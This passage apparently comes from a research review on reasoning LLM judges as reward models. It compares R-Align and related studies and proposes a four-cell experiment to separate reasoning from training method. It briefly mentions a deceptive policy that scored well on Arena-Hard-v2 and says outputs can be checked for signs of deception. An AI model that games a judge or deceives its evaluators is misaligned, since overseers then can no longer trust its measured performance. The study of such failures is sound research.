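Among judges that reason, the quality of the reasoning may predict training results better than accuracy does. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, the larger version of Reward Reasoning Model. The two judges' accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three test sets, yet a policy built on Qwen3-8B kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and got much worse with RRM-32B.

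To look for the cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, one of the test sets, the reasons didn't match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the judges used for training, policy performance correlated with accuracy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test set, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right. However, there were only about seven judges, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 ranged from about 73% to 76%, so narrow a range that accuracy was unlikely to predict much.

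A controlled experiment in the same study is more convincing. Lai and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges in the same way, except that one was rewarded for any correct verdict and the other only if its reasons were also sound. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three test sets, but over eight benchmarks the policy trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 57.6 and the policy trained with the other averaged 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Some of this advantage came on tests with checkable answers, so it doesn't depend entirely on another judge's opinion. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the starting model scored 67.6%. Its score fell to 58.3% after training with the 8-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, but only to 64.2% with the judge that also needed sound reasons.

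Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewarded judges for giving the same reasons as human experts. A policy trained with such a judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-v2, compared with 62.0% for a policy whose judge was trained on verdicts alone. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the two policies scored 21.2% and 19.1%. This evidence is weaker because the judge with the better reasons was also more accurate, and because Arena-Hard-v2 is the benchmark on which a deceptive policy scored so well.

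### How to separate reasoning from training method

A researcher could separate the effects of reasoning and training method by training four kinds of judge on the same labels:

| | Imitation | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answer-only** | Copies the label | Samples one-token verdicts and gets a reward for correct ones |
| **Reasoning** | Copies traces that end in the label | Samples traces and gets a reward for correct verdicts |

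Raychev and colleagues trained policies with judges from the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both reasoning and training method. Comparing judges within a column would show the effect of reasoning, and comparing them within a row would show the effect of training method. It would be simpler to train policies with Wu and colleagues' judge, both with and without its reasoning, because its weights are the same either way.

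Either way, each judge should train several policies to show how much the results vary by chance. People should also label pairs of responses collected from the policies at several points in training, which would show whether the judge's accuracy falls as the policy changes. People should compare the final policies too. If that costs too much, the researcher could use two reference judges from other model families, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and read a sample of the outputs for signs of deception. Including some problems with checkable answers, and a policy trained directly on those answers as Wang did, would show how much improvement was possible.
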